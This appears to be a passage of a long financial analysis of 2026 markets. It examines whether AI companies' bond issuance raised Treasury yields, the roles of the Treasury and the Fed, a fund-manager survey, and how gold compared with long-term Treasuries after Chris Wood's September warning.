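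Yardeni QuickTakes compared the announcement to one by Bessent's predecessor, Janet Yellen. The 10-year yield rose from 4% to 5% in the three months before November 2023, then fell after she said the Treasury would rely more on short-term bills. But inflation was already falling in late 2023 and the Fed had stopped raising rates, so Yellen's decision doesn't fully explain the drop. Bessent had neither advantage. The Economist's *Scott Bessent tries to drive down US Treasury yields* pointed out that he had also criticized Yellen's approach as "activist Treasury issuance."

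Thomas Simons, a colleague of Wood's and the chief US economist at Jefferies, said the announcement felt "shot from the hip" and broke with the Treasury's tradition of regular and predictable debt sales. He wasn't responding to Wood. Investors who can't predict what the Treasury will sell may want a higher yield for holding its bonds, a cost that the arithmetic leaves out. Stanley Druckenmiller, the hedge fund manager and Bessent's former mentor, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration was interfering with a healthy market, Axios reported.

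If companies had acted on Bessent's remark about five-year bonds, that might have done more to lower yields than his buybacks. The 30-year dollar bonds that hyperscalers had sold by late May amounted to $64 billion in 10-year equivalents. As five-year bonds, they would have amounted to about $18 billion, or $46 billion less. The extra buybacks remove roughly $22 billion on the same scale, if the Treasury buys bonds from the middle of each maturity range. But five-year borrowing would have left the companies more exposed, because they would have to repay or refinance in 2031, perhaps just after the kind of bust that Wood expects.

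### Was the Treasury doing more than the Fed?

Wood is right about what the Treasury and the Fed were trying to do in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Warsh had suggested tighter conditions in the long-term bond market help the Fed. Bessent was trying to loosen those conditions.

The Fed was also preparing to hold fewer long bonds. Its Treasury purchases were in short-term bills, and a committee on its holdings was due to report in December. Jon Hilsenrath, who covered the Fed for many years as a journalist, told Fortune (2026) that the committee would almost certainly conclude that the Fed owned too many long-term Treasuries and had to own fewer. Private investors would then have to hold more of them. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury would adjust to any such change, which would presumably mean selling fewer long bonds.

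The claim is much weaker as an explanation of why yields weren't higher. The Fed still holds the long bonds it bought in earlier years, and those holdings probably keep yields down more than $14 billion of extra buybacks could. The Fed also influences how much inflation investors expect. If expected inflation rose by one percentage point, the 10-year yield would rise by about 100 basis points, over thirty times the rough estimate for the buybacks. The Fed's willingness to raise rates is a likely reason that expected inflation didn't rise that much.

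The 2-year yield rose much more than the 30-year yield between late August and mid-October. Larger purchases of long bonds would help produce that pattern, and so would a rate increase that persuaded investors inflation would come down, so it is hard to separate the two institutions' effects. Given the size of the purchases, the Fed's rate increase is the more plausible cause.

Wood's further point, that AI borrowing made the Treasury's task harder, is better supported. Alphabet raised $29 billion in August, twice the minimum increase in Treasury buybacks over the whole period to 4 November. The hyperscalers may have issued enough long bonds in their busiest week that autumn to replace all those that the extra buybacks removed.

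### Warsh on AI and inflation

Warsh (2026) said in *In Our Time*, his speech at Jackson Hole on 28 August, that business investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9% over four quarters, the fastest since 2021. He thought AI construction likely accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. He did not mention AI when he discussed inflation, which was 3.7% over twelve months and 4.1% at an annual rate over six. He said responsibility for 65 months of high inflation "sits squarely with the central bank."

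Central bankers have reason to speak this way, because blaming one industry could sound like an excuse. Warsh also gave figures that make AI look like a partial cause at most. Of the 199 components of the PCE price index, 54% had risen by more than 3% in a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Computers, software and electricity are only a few of those components. The count gives every component equal weight, but it shows that price increases were much more widespread than a chip shortage could directly explain.

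Warsh offered more support for the idea that AI raises real interest rates. He said times had changed since the years around the 2008 financial crisis, when economists worried that the world had more savings than good uses for them. More investment opportunities for the same savings should mean higher real yields, although he did not draw that conclusion. He left open whether future AI models would need even more capital or would help find what he called "a capital-light solution."

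Warsh's speech also suggests that AI bonds could raise Treasury yields without drawing buyers away from Treasuries. He noted that companies were selling large amounts of debt at narrow credit spreads, and he took this as one sign that Fed policy was not holding the economy back. If heavy borrowing by hyperscalers makes credit look easy, it strengthens the case for a rate increase, which lifts short-term yields in particular. That fits the autumn's pattern better than a glut of 30-year bonds does. Still, Warsh was describing the whole credit market, and he would probably have worried about 3.7% inflation even if the hyperscalers had borrowed nothing.

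### The fund managers' survey

In Bank of America's August poll of fund managers, 38% named AI hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a "systemic credit event," meaning a wave of defaults or losses that spreads through the financial system, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Equity overweight surges to highest level since 2021 in BofA survey*. The monthly poll ran from 7 to 13 August and covered 180 people who manage $525 billion between them, Jones (2026) reports in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*. Mallaby and Patterson introduced their podcast with this result. Patterson put the figure at almost 40% and described the event as a panic in the debt market.

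Managers had to name a source even if they thought a crisis very unlikely, so 38% is not the share who expect one. The same managers were unusually optimistic. They held only 3.5% of their portfolios in cash, and their preference for shares was the strongest since November 2021. The answer also gives little support to Wood's September argument, because a manager who fears a credit crisis has a reason to own the long-term government bonds that Wood advises against. The question is more relevant to his October warning about lenders losing confidence in AI.

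The August figure was down from July, when 48% named the hyperscalers, according to Benzinga's *Why Fund Managers Now Fear AI Capex More Than Iran*. In February, 30% had named them and 43% had chosen private equity and private credit, according to Investment Week. In May, the hyperscalers' share was 34%, and lending outside the banks was still the more common answer, according to BofA Global Research (2026). With 180 respondents, chance could easily move a result near 40% by seven points in either direction. The rise since February is probably real, but the drop between July and August may be partly noise.

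In a separate Bank of America survey, 23% of investors in highly rated corporate debt named an AI bubble as their main concern in February, up from 9% in December, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026).

Surveys like these show what professional investors fear, but they are a poor guide to what will happen. In August 72% of the fund managers said the Fed would not raise rates before the November midterm elections. The Fed raised them on 16 September, five weeks after most of the managers had answered. They have done better so far on AI spending, where 71% expected no hyperscaler to announce a cut this year. The survey had no question on whether AI bonds were raising Treasury yields. The closest one was about the biggest risk to markets, and the 27% who chose a disorderly rise in bond yields did not have to give a cause.

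### Who is crowding out whom?

Many bond managers supported Wood's argument about the funding channel. Tony Rodriguez, head of fixed income strategy at the fund company Nuveen, told Axios that greater demand for capital was "pushing up rates for everybody globally." Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments said the flood of corporate bonds was competing directly with long-dated Treasuries. Ma reported that Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity called this "reverse crowding out," because economists had traditionally worried that government borrowing would squeeze companies.

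Mallaby thinks the traditional worry was right. He grants that hyperscalers' bonds must compete with the government's at the margin, and that some funds have bought Meta's bonds instead of Treasuries. But he blames high yields mainly on the deficit, inflation and unpredictable policy. In his view, Bessent has the story "back to front," and federal borrowing is raising costs for AI companies, even though the administration says it wants them to win a race with China.

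Both sides can be right about the mechanism, since any large borrower raises the rate that every other borrower pays. They disagree about which borrower to blame for higher yields. The government borrows far more, which supports Mallaby on why yields are high, but the hyperscalers' borrowing has grown more, which gives Wood a case about why yields rose in 2026 that Mallaby doesn't answer. The hyperscalers' bond sales grew from $108 billion to a pace of about $335 billion a year, an increase equal to 0.7% of GDP. Bessent put the deficit for calendar 2025 at about 5.7% of GDP, and this fiscal year's is close to 6%, an increase of about 0.3 points, though the two deficit figures cover different periods.

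AI investment may also be adding to the deficit itself. Bessent said that one reason for the government's shortfall was a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of factories and equipment at once. He did not mention data centers, but servers are equipment. Suppose a profitable company buys $100 billion of servers that it would otherwise deduct evenly over five years. It deducts $100 billion in the first year instead of $20 billion, and at a tax rate of 21% it pays

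($100 billion − $20 billion) × 21% ≈ $17 billion

less tax that year. The government gets the money back over the next four years, but it has to borrow in the meantime. This would strengthen Wood's argument, since AI construction would then increase the supply of Treasuries as well as corporate bonds, even when companies pay in cash.

Some of the bonds that fund AI spending compete with Treasuries more directly than others. Alekseeva notes that many institutions can take only limited credit risk. Microsoft has a higher credit rating than the US government, so its bonds would be the closest substitute for Treasuries, but it was not on August's list of the year's main borrowers. Oracle was on that list, but S&P cut its rating in July to one step above junk, so a pension fund that wants something as safe as a Treasury won't choose its bonds.

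Most of these people have an interest in the views they express. A bond manager who tells clients that a temporary wave of AI borrowing has raised yields is also telling them that bonds are cheap. Bessent, who has called himself the country's top bond salesman, would rather blame companies than deficits for low bond prices, especially before an election. Torsten Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which lends to AI projects, and he told the podcast that private credit was much safer than the banks of 2008. He pointed out that the specialized funds behind many data centers borrow only one to two times their capital, while Lehman Brothers and its peers borrowed more than thirty times theirs. Those figures can be checked, whatever his interests. But he also said that data center construction was growing much faster, relative to the economy, than fiber-optic networks did before the 2001 recession.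 That warning deserves some extra weight because it goes against his employer's interest.

The borrowers under most pressure may be neither the government nor the AI companies. Warsh named housing and agriculture as sectors showing strain.

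## Gold and long-term Treasuries as investments

Wood was right to avoid long-term Treasuries in September, but gold, which he preferred, did much worse. Gold fell about 13% between 2 September and 4 December, while a 30-year Treasury probably lost around 2% including interest. His case for gold depends on how governments respond to high yields, and by early December they had not responded as he expects.

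### Why Wood prefers gold

A government with large debts benefits from low interest rates. Investors hold about $32 trillion of tradable Treasuries, so each extra percentage point of yield eventually costs the government $320 billion a year. If officials hold yields below what inflation warrants, lenders bear part of that cost instead. Suppose a bond yields 3% while prices rise 4% a year. An investor who puts in $1,000 and reinvests the interest ends up, after ten years, with the purchasing power of

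$1,000 × (1.03/1.04)¹⁰ ≈ $908

in today's money. Economists call this financial repression. It often requires the central bank to buy bonds with newly created money, which can weaken the currency. Gold has no issuer who can create more of it, and mines add to the supply slowly.

Fortune (2025) reported that some investors were already moving from government bonds to gold in October 2025 because they no longer considered heavily indebted governments a safe haven. Wood's argument about AI gives them another reason, because officials have to work harder to hold down long-term yields if the hyperscalers' bonds push them up. According to the Free Press Journal, he thinks the pressure on bond markets strengthens the case for assets that protect against a weaker currency.

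Jeff Currie, who used to run commodities research at Goldman Sachs, believes financial repression has begun. In a September interview, summarized by 赵 in *商品大佬Jeff Currie：美财政部大搞“金融压制”*, he cited the Treasury's bond buybacks and an annual interest bill of $1.1 trillion, which he expected to reach $1.5 trillion.

Treasuries were yielding more than inflation. In late August the 10-year Treasury yielded 4.73% while consumer prices were rising 3.4% a year. By mid-November, real yields on 10-year and 30-year Treasuries were at their highest in more than two decades, according to *Why Is Gold Falling So Much?* (Brooks, 2026). Early in the year Jefferies had warned that officials might cap long-term yields if they rose above 5%, according to *Macro forces driving metals jump still intact* (The Northern Miner). The 30-year yield passed 5% and the 10-year yield followed in the autumn, but officials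 imposed no cap and the Fed raised its rate. Buying gold for Wood's reason is therefore a bet that officials will change policy.

### A pension portfolio without bonds

Wood has published a model portfolio for US pension funds since the early 2000s. Morris reports in *Bitcoin and Gold in 2026 with Chris Wood* that the portfolio held 45% gold, 25% gold miners and 30% Asian shares earlier in 2026. Wood had recently removed bitcoin from it, a decision he described as tactical, but he kept his own bitcoin. Morris, whose firm promotes a combination of bitcoin and gold, writes that Wood sees gold as the natural replacement for a bond market that is past its best. Morris adds that gold would lose its appeal if central banks raised rates and stopped printing money, but he thinks politicians seeking reelection are unlikely to allow that.

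This is an unusual portfolio for a pension fund, which owes its members fixed sums many years from now. To pay $1,000 in 30 years, a fund needs about $215 today if it can earn 5.25% a year, but $287 if it can earn only 4.25%. That one-point fall in yields raises the amount the fund needs by a third, but it also raises the value of long-term bonds. Gold may gain too, but it isn't guaranteed to. Most funds that have bought gold seem to want some protection that bonds no longer provide, without giving up bonds altogether. McClelland (2026) reports in *Pension funds use gold as bond hedge weakens* that gold has become a lasting part of some of their portfolios.

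### The cost of owning gold

The main objection to gold is that it pays no income, so the higher real yields expected from the funding channel should make it less attractive. A gold owner gave up a 21% gain in purchasing power over a decade at January's 10-year real yield of 1.94%, and a 27% gain at early August's 2.41%.

Gold and the shares of gold miners have often fallen sharply when real yields rose. Jefferies analysts, quoted by Kitco News, measured their losses over three months in earlier episodes:

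| Episode | Gold | Gold miners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013, when the Fed prepared to tighten policy | −22.9% | −35.3% |
| 2018, around the peak in real yields | −5.0% | −17.0% |
| 2022, as the Fed raised rates | −6.7% | −28.6% |

The recovery after each drop depended on whether real yields came down again. Gold-mining stocks barely recovered in the year after the 2013 drop but surged after the one in 2018. The worst decline was much larger than any of these. According to Cambridge Associates' *Has Gold Found a Bottom?*, gold lost more than half its value in the 18 months after its 1980 peak, when real interest rates rose steeply.

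Higher real yields can explain only part of gold's fall in 2026, however. Suppose investors have a fixed idea of what gold will be worth, after inflation, in ten years. If the return they could earn elsewhere rises from 1.94% to 2.41%, the price they will pay today changes by

(1.0194/1.0241)¹⁰ − 1 ≈ −4.5%.

With a 30-year horizon, the fall is about 13%. By early August, gold was down about 25% from its January peak. Some of the difference was probably due to speculators selling, since gold had risen extremely fast. Investors may also have decided that financial repression was less likely once they expected the Fed to raise rates.

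### Did central banks break the link with interest rates?

Many gold investors think real yields matter less than they used to because central banks now buy gold for political reasons. Currie dates the change to American sanctions on Russian businessmen in 2018 and the later war in Ukraine. Other governments saw that the United States could cut them off from their dollar assets, and he says they concluded they should stop holding those assets. A central bank that fears sanctions won't sell its gold to earn an extra half a point on Treasuries.

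Central banks bought 863 tonnes of gold in 2025, compared with an average of about 473 tonnes a year from 2010 to 2021, according to Kitco's *'Biggest defeat since Vietnam'* (2026). They bought another 675 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, 6% more than in the same period of 2025, according to 金融界's *三季度全球央行及官方机构净购金321吨* (2026). In the third quarter alone they bought 321 tonnes, the most since late 2024. China and Poland were the biggest buyers among those that disclosed their purchases.

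Late in 2025, gold also overtook Treasuries as the world's largest reserve asset, mostly because its price rose rather than because of a flight from the dollar. New Kerala's *Jefferies Reveals Gold Strategy* put central banks' gold at $4.70 trillion that November, or about 36,500 tonnes at $4,000 an ounce. The year's purchases added only 2.4% to that tonnage, while the price rose by more than 50%.

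The gold price also did not closely follow central banks' buying. According to the World Gold Council, an industry association, central banks bought 365 tonnes in the last quarter of 2024 and 220 tonnes in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 40%. Over the same period, the average gold price rose 30%, from $2,663 to $3,457. Quarterly purchases by gold-backed exchange-traded funds, which ordinary investors can buy like shares, rose from 19 tonnes to 222. This supports the view of the manager of Jupiter's gold and silver fund, who told Sanders (2026), in *Jupiter’s Naylor-Leyland*, that central banks had relatively little to do with the rally. Central banks may still have made the rally possible by taking gold off the market for years beforehand.

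Sanctions give governments a reason to own gold, but some central banks sell it when a war or energy costs leave them short of money. After the Iran war began, Türkiye sold or lent about 130 tonnes to support its currency and pay for energy, according to Kitco's *Gold SWOT* (2026). Holmes (2026) notes in *Gold SWOT* that Russia, the country with the most reason to fear sanctions, has been reducing its gold at the fastest pace in at least 25 years.

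Gold's link with interest rates weakened for a while and then returned. Early in 2026, the gold price and 2-year Treasury yields had a slight tendency to rise together. By May their correlation was about −0.6, according to UBS's *Gold can regain momentum as tightening fears fade* (2026). At −1 they would always move in exact opposition; at −0.6, changes in one could account for about 36% (0.6²) of the variation in the other. Central banks may limit how far gold falls, but they have not protected it from higher yields, as Currie claims.

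### Returns after Wood's letter

The nearest available gold price to Wood's warning is $4,381.50 on 2 September. On 4 December gold traded at $3,793.40, according to Kitco's *Gold climbs toward $3,800, silver gains* (2026). The loss is

($3,793.40 − $4,381.50)/$4,381.50 ≈ −13.4%.

Gold fell to a low of about $3,427 in late November, 22% below the September price (Hoffman, 2026, *Wall Street abandons bearish bias after gold flirts with $3,800*). It then rebounded, helped by a report that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November.

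Shares in gold miners usually move more than gold because the miners' costs don't fall with its price. A mine that spends $2,000 to produce an ounce would have earned about $2,380 per ounce in early September and $1,790 in early December, a drop of 25%. If miners' shares fell as much relative to gold as they did in 2013, they lost about 21%. These are estimates, since share prices also depend on energy costs and on where investors think gold is heading. Miners also tend to gain more when gold rises. A fund of gold miners had gained 127% in 2025 by the autumn, while gold had gained a little over 50%, according to MoneyShow (2025).

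For Treasuries, interest makes up for some of the fall in price. Take a 30-year bond that pays $52.50 a year and trades at $1,000, a yield of 5.25%. If its yield rises by 25 basis points to 5.5%, new bonds pay $55, so its owner misses out on $2.50 a year for 30 years. Discounted at 5.5%, those missing payments are worth

$2.50 × (1 − 1.055⁻³⁰)/0.055 ≈ $36.

The bond's price falls 3.6%, to about $964. Over three months the owner also earns about $13 of interest, which reduces the loss to $23, or 2.3%. After about eight months, the interest would cover the whole loss.

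That example is probably close to what happened. The 10-year yield rose about 27 basis points, from 4.73% in late August to around 5% in early December. The 30-year yield had risen only 16 basis points by mid-October, so the actual loss on a 30-year bond may have been smaller than in the example.

| Investment | Approximate return, early September to 4 December |
| --- | --- |
| Cash | +1% |
| 10-year Treasury, with interest | −1% |
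| 30-year Treasury, with interest, if its yield rose 25 basis points | −2% |
| Gold | −13% |
| Gold miners (estimate) | −21% to −25% |

If Wood's pension portfolio still had the same weights, losses on gold and mining shares would have reduced its value by about 11%. Asian shares would have had to gain well over a third in three months to offset that.

The gap is smaller over a longer part of the year. By late October, gold was down 7.1% in 2026 and government bonds were down 3.3%, while cash had returned 3.1%, according to Bank of America figures reported by 卜. The bond figure includes short-term bonds, so long Treasuries did worse. An investor who bought a 30-year Treasury at February's low yield of 4.64% had lost nearly 9% by 15 October, even after interest. Bank of America's figures also imply that gold began the year at $4,300 to $4,450 an ounce, so by 4 December it was down 12% to 15%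 for the year.

Wood's late-July advice to start buying gold has also turned out badly. It looked well timed in August, but anyone who bought at about $4,000 was down 5% by early December.

### Why gold fell along with AI shares

Wood expected trouble in the AI industry to help gold by stopping the Fed from raising rates, but gold fell when the trouble came in November. Reuters' *AI trade's wild November ride batters Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell as much as 19% from its record high. Gold lost 9.3% in the week to 20 November.

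One explanation is that investors with losses on technology shares had to sell whatever they could to raise cash. In *Gold is being treated 'like an AI stock, which it's not'* (Szafron, 2026), wealth manager Peter Boockvar saw a "forced seller" as early as October because gold had begun to move closely with the S&P 500. Brooks used a regression to relate gold's daily changes to real 2-year yields, oil prices and the stock market. He found that rising real yields had only a minor effect in mid-November and that most of the fall was unexplained. He calls this unexplained part a "fear factor", but it includes everything his model omits, so it is consistent with forced selling but can't prove it.

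Christensen (2026), in *BCA Research ends four-year bullish gold trade*, reports that Roukaya Ibrahim of the research firm BCA had a different emphasis and considered the strong dollar the biggest obstacle for gold. The US Dollar Index had climbed back above 100, which is awkward for anyone who bought gold expecting a weaker dollar. They could still be right, though, because the index compares the dollar with other currencies, and all currencies, including the dollar, can lose value against goods at once.

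Gold also fell at first in the crises of 2008 and March 2020, then recovered after central banks eased policy. Wood seems to expect a repeat. According to Business Today (2026), he advised investors in late November to accumulate gold during the sell-off because he saw financial stress growing and thought the Fed might reverse course. He warned that gold could fall further first. But on 4 December investors still thought the Fed would probably raise rates again the following week.

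### The case for bonds

Karoui of Pimco argues that high yields make bonds a better cushion. In the example above, the 30-year bond's yield could rise by about 37 basis points over a year before its owner lost money. A 30-year bond yielding 2%, as Treasuries did in February 2020, could withstand a rise of only about 9 basis points. The past few years, when gold returned 15% a year and 10-year Treasuries lost 4% a year according to Bank of America, are therefore a limited guide, because the bonds started that period with yields that offered almost no cushion.

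Karoui thinks the protection is especially valuable if growth slows. So far he has been partly right. An investor who bought 10-year Treasuries at a yield of roughly 4.5% in late May, when he made the argument, was down about 1% in early December. But Treasury prices rose on the worst day for AI in October, whereas gold struggled later that month even as real yields fell, according to ActionForex's *Gold's $4,000 Looks Indefensible as Liquidation Fears Overshadow Treasury Rally* (2026). Treasuries were the better hedge against an AI bust during the autumn, but they would not protect against one in which inflation stayed high.

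Investors can hold both gold and Treasuries. Kitco News reported that the asset manager Schroders bought gold in late August and said that higher real yields had made US government bonds better value. Kristina Hooper of the investment firm Man Group warned against buying very long bonds because yields could still rise a lot. In Kitco's *Rising inflation risks and bond yields put portfolio diversification back in focus* (2026), she recommended a mix that includes gold and other commodities, which have done well when high inflation and weak growth coincide.

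On 29 October, Michael Hartnett, an investment strategist at Bank of America, called technology companies' bonds "diamonds in the rough." Their returns relative to other highly rated corporate bonds had fallen to a 30-year low, and long-dated bonds from companies such as Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia yielded 6% to 8%. Hartnett and Wood agree that heavy borrowing has hurt these bonds, but Wood treats this as a warning, while Hartnett thinks the bonds now pay buyers enough to make up for it.

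The risk is that continued borrowing widens spreads further. On a 30-year bond, an extra percentage point of yield, earned over a year, offsets the loss from only about 8 basis points of widening. Spreads on hyperscalers' 10-year bonds had already widened by about 50 basis points in 2026, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), and Goldman expected the companies to borrow $420 billion in 2027. An investor who holds the bonds until they mature can ignore changes in the spread as long as the companies repay, but it is hard to judge 30 years ahead whether they will.

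In the week of Hartnett's note, investors withdrew $1.7 billion from gold funds, the first weekly outflow since July. At $4,000 an ounce, this is about 13 tonnes, or 0.3% of the record 4,256 tonnes that gold-backed funds held at the end of September. The outflow was small compared with the $31 billion the funds had taken in over the third quarter. Ibrahim is more worried about the size of the funds' holdings, because investors could sell far more if the price kept falling.

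Forecasters still expect gold to recover. Holmes reports that UBS predicts $5,000 an ounce in late 2027 and Goldman predicts $4,650 by the end of that year. Goldman's target was $5,400 before the autumn, so it has lowered its forecast as the price has fallen.

### Would a profit have proved Wood right?

Wood's investment advice can fail even if his economics is correct. If AI borrowing raises real yields, as he argues, investors give up more real interest by holding gold. A loss on gold is therefore slightly more likely if the funding channel is strong, so it isn't evidence against that channel.

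The advice can also succeed for reasons unrelated to AI. Avoiding long-term Treasuries paid off this autumn, but the Fed's rate increase and high inflation readings would have lowered their prices anyway. Gold could jump if China bought more of it, or if peace with Iran lowered oil prices and allowed the Fed to cut rates. It could even rise if data center construction collapsed and the inflation Wood warned about ended.

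Three months is also a short test for something as volatile as gold. If its price typically moves by 20% in a year, chance alone would typically move it by

20% × √(3/12) = 10%

in three months, so a drop of 13% is not unusual. The prices of memory chips, computers and electricity are a much better test of whether AI construction is inflationary, and gold would be a poor guide to them even over several years.
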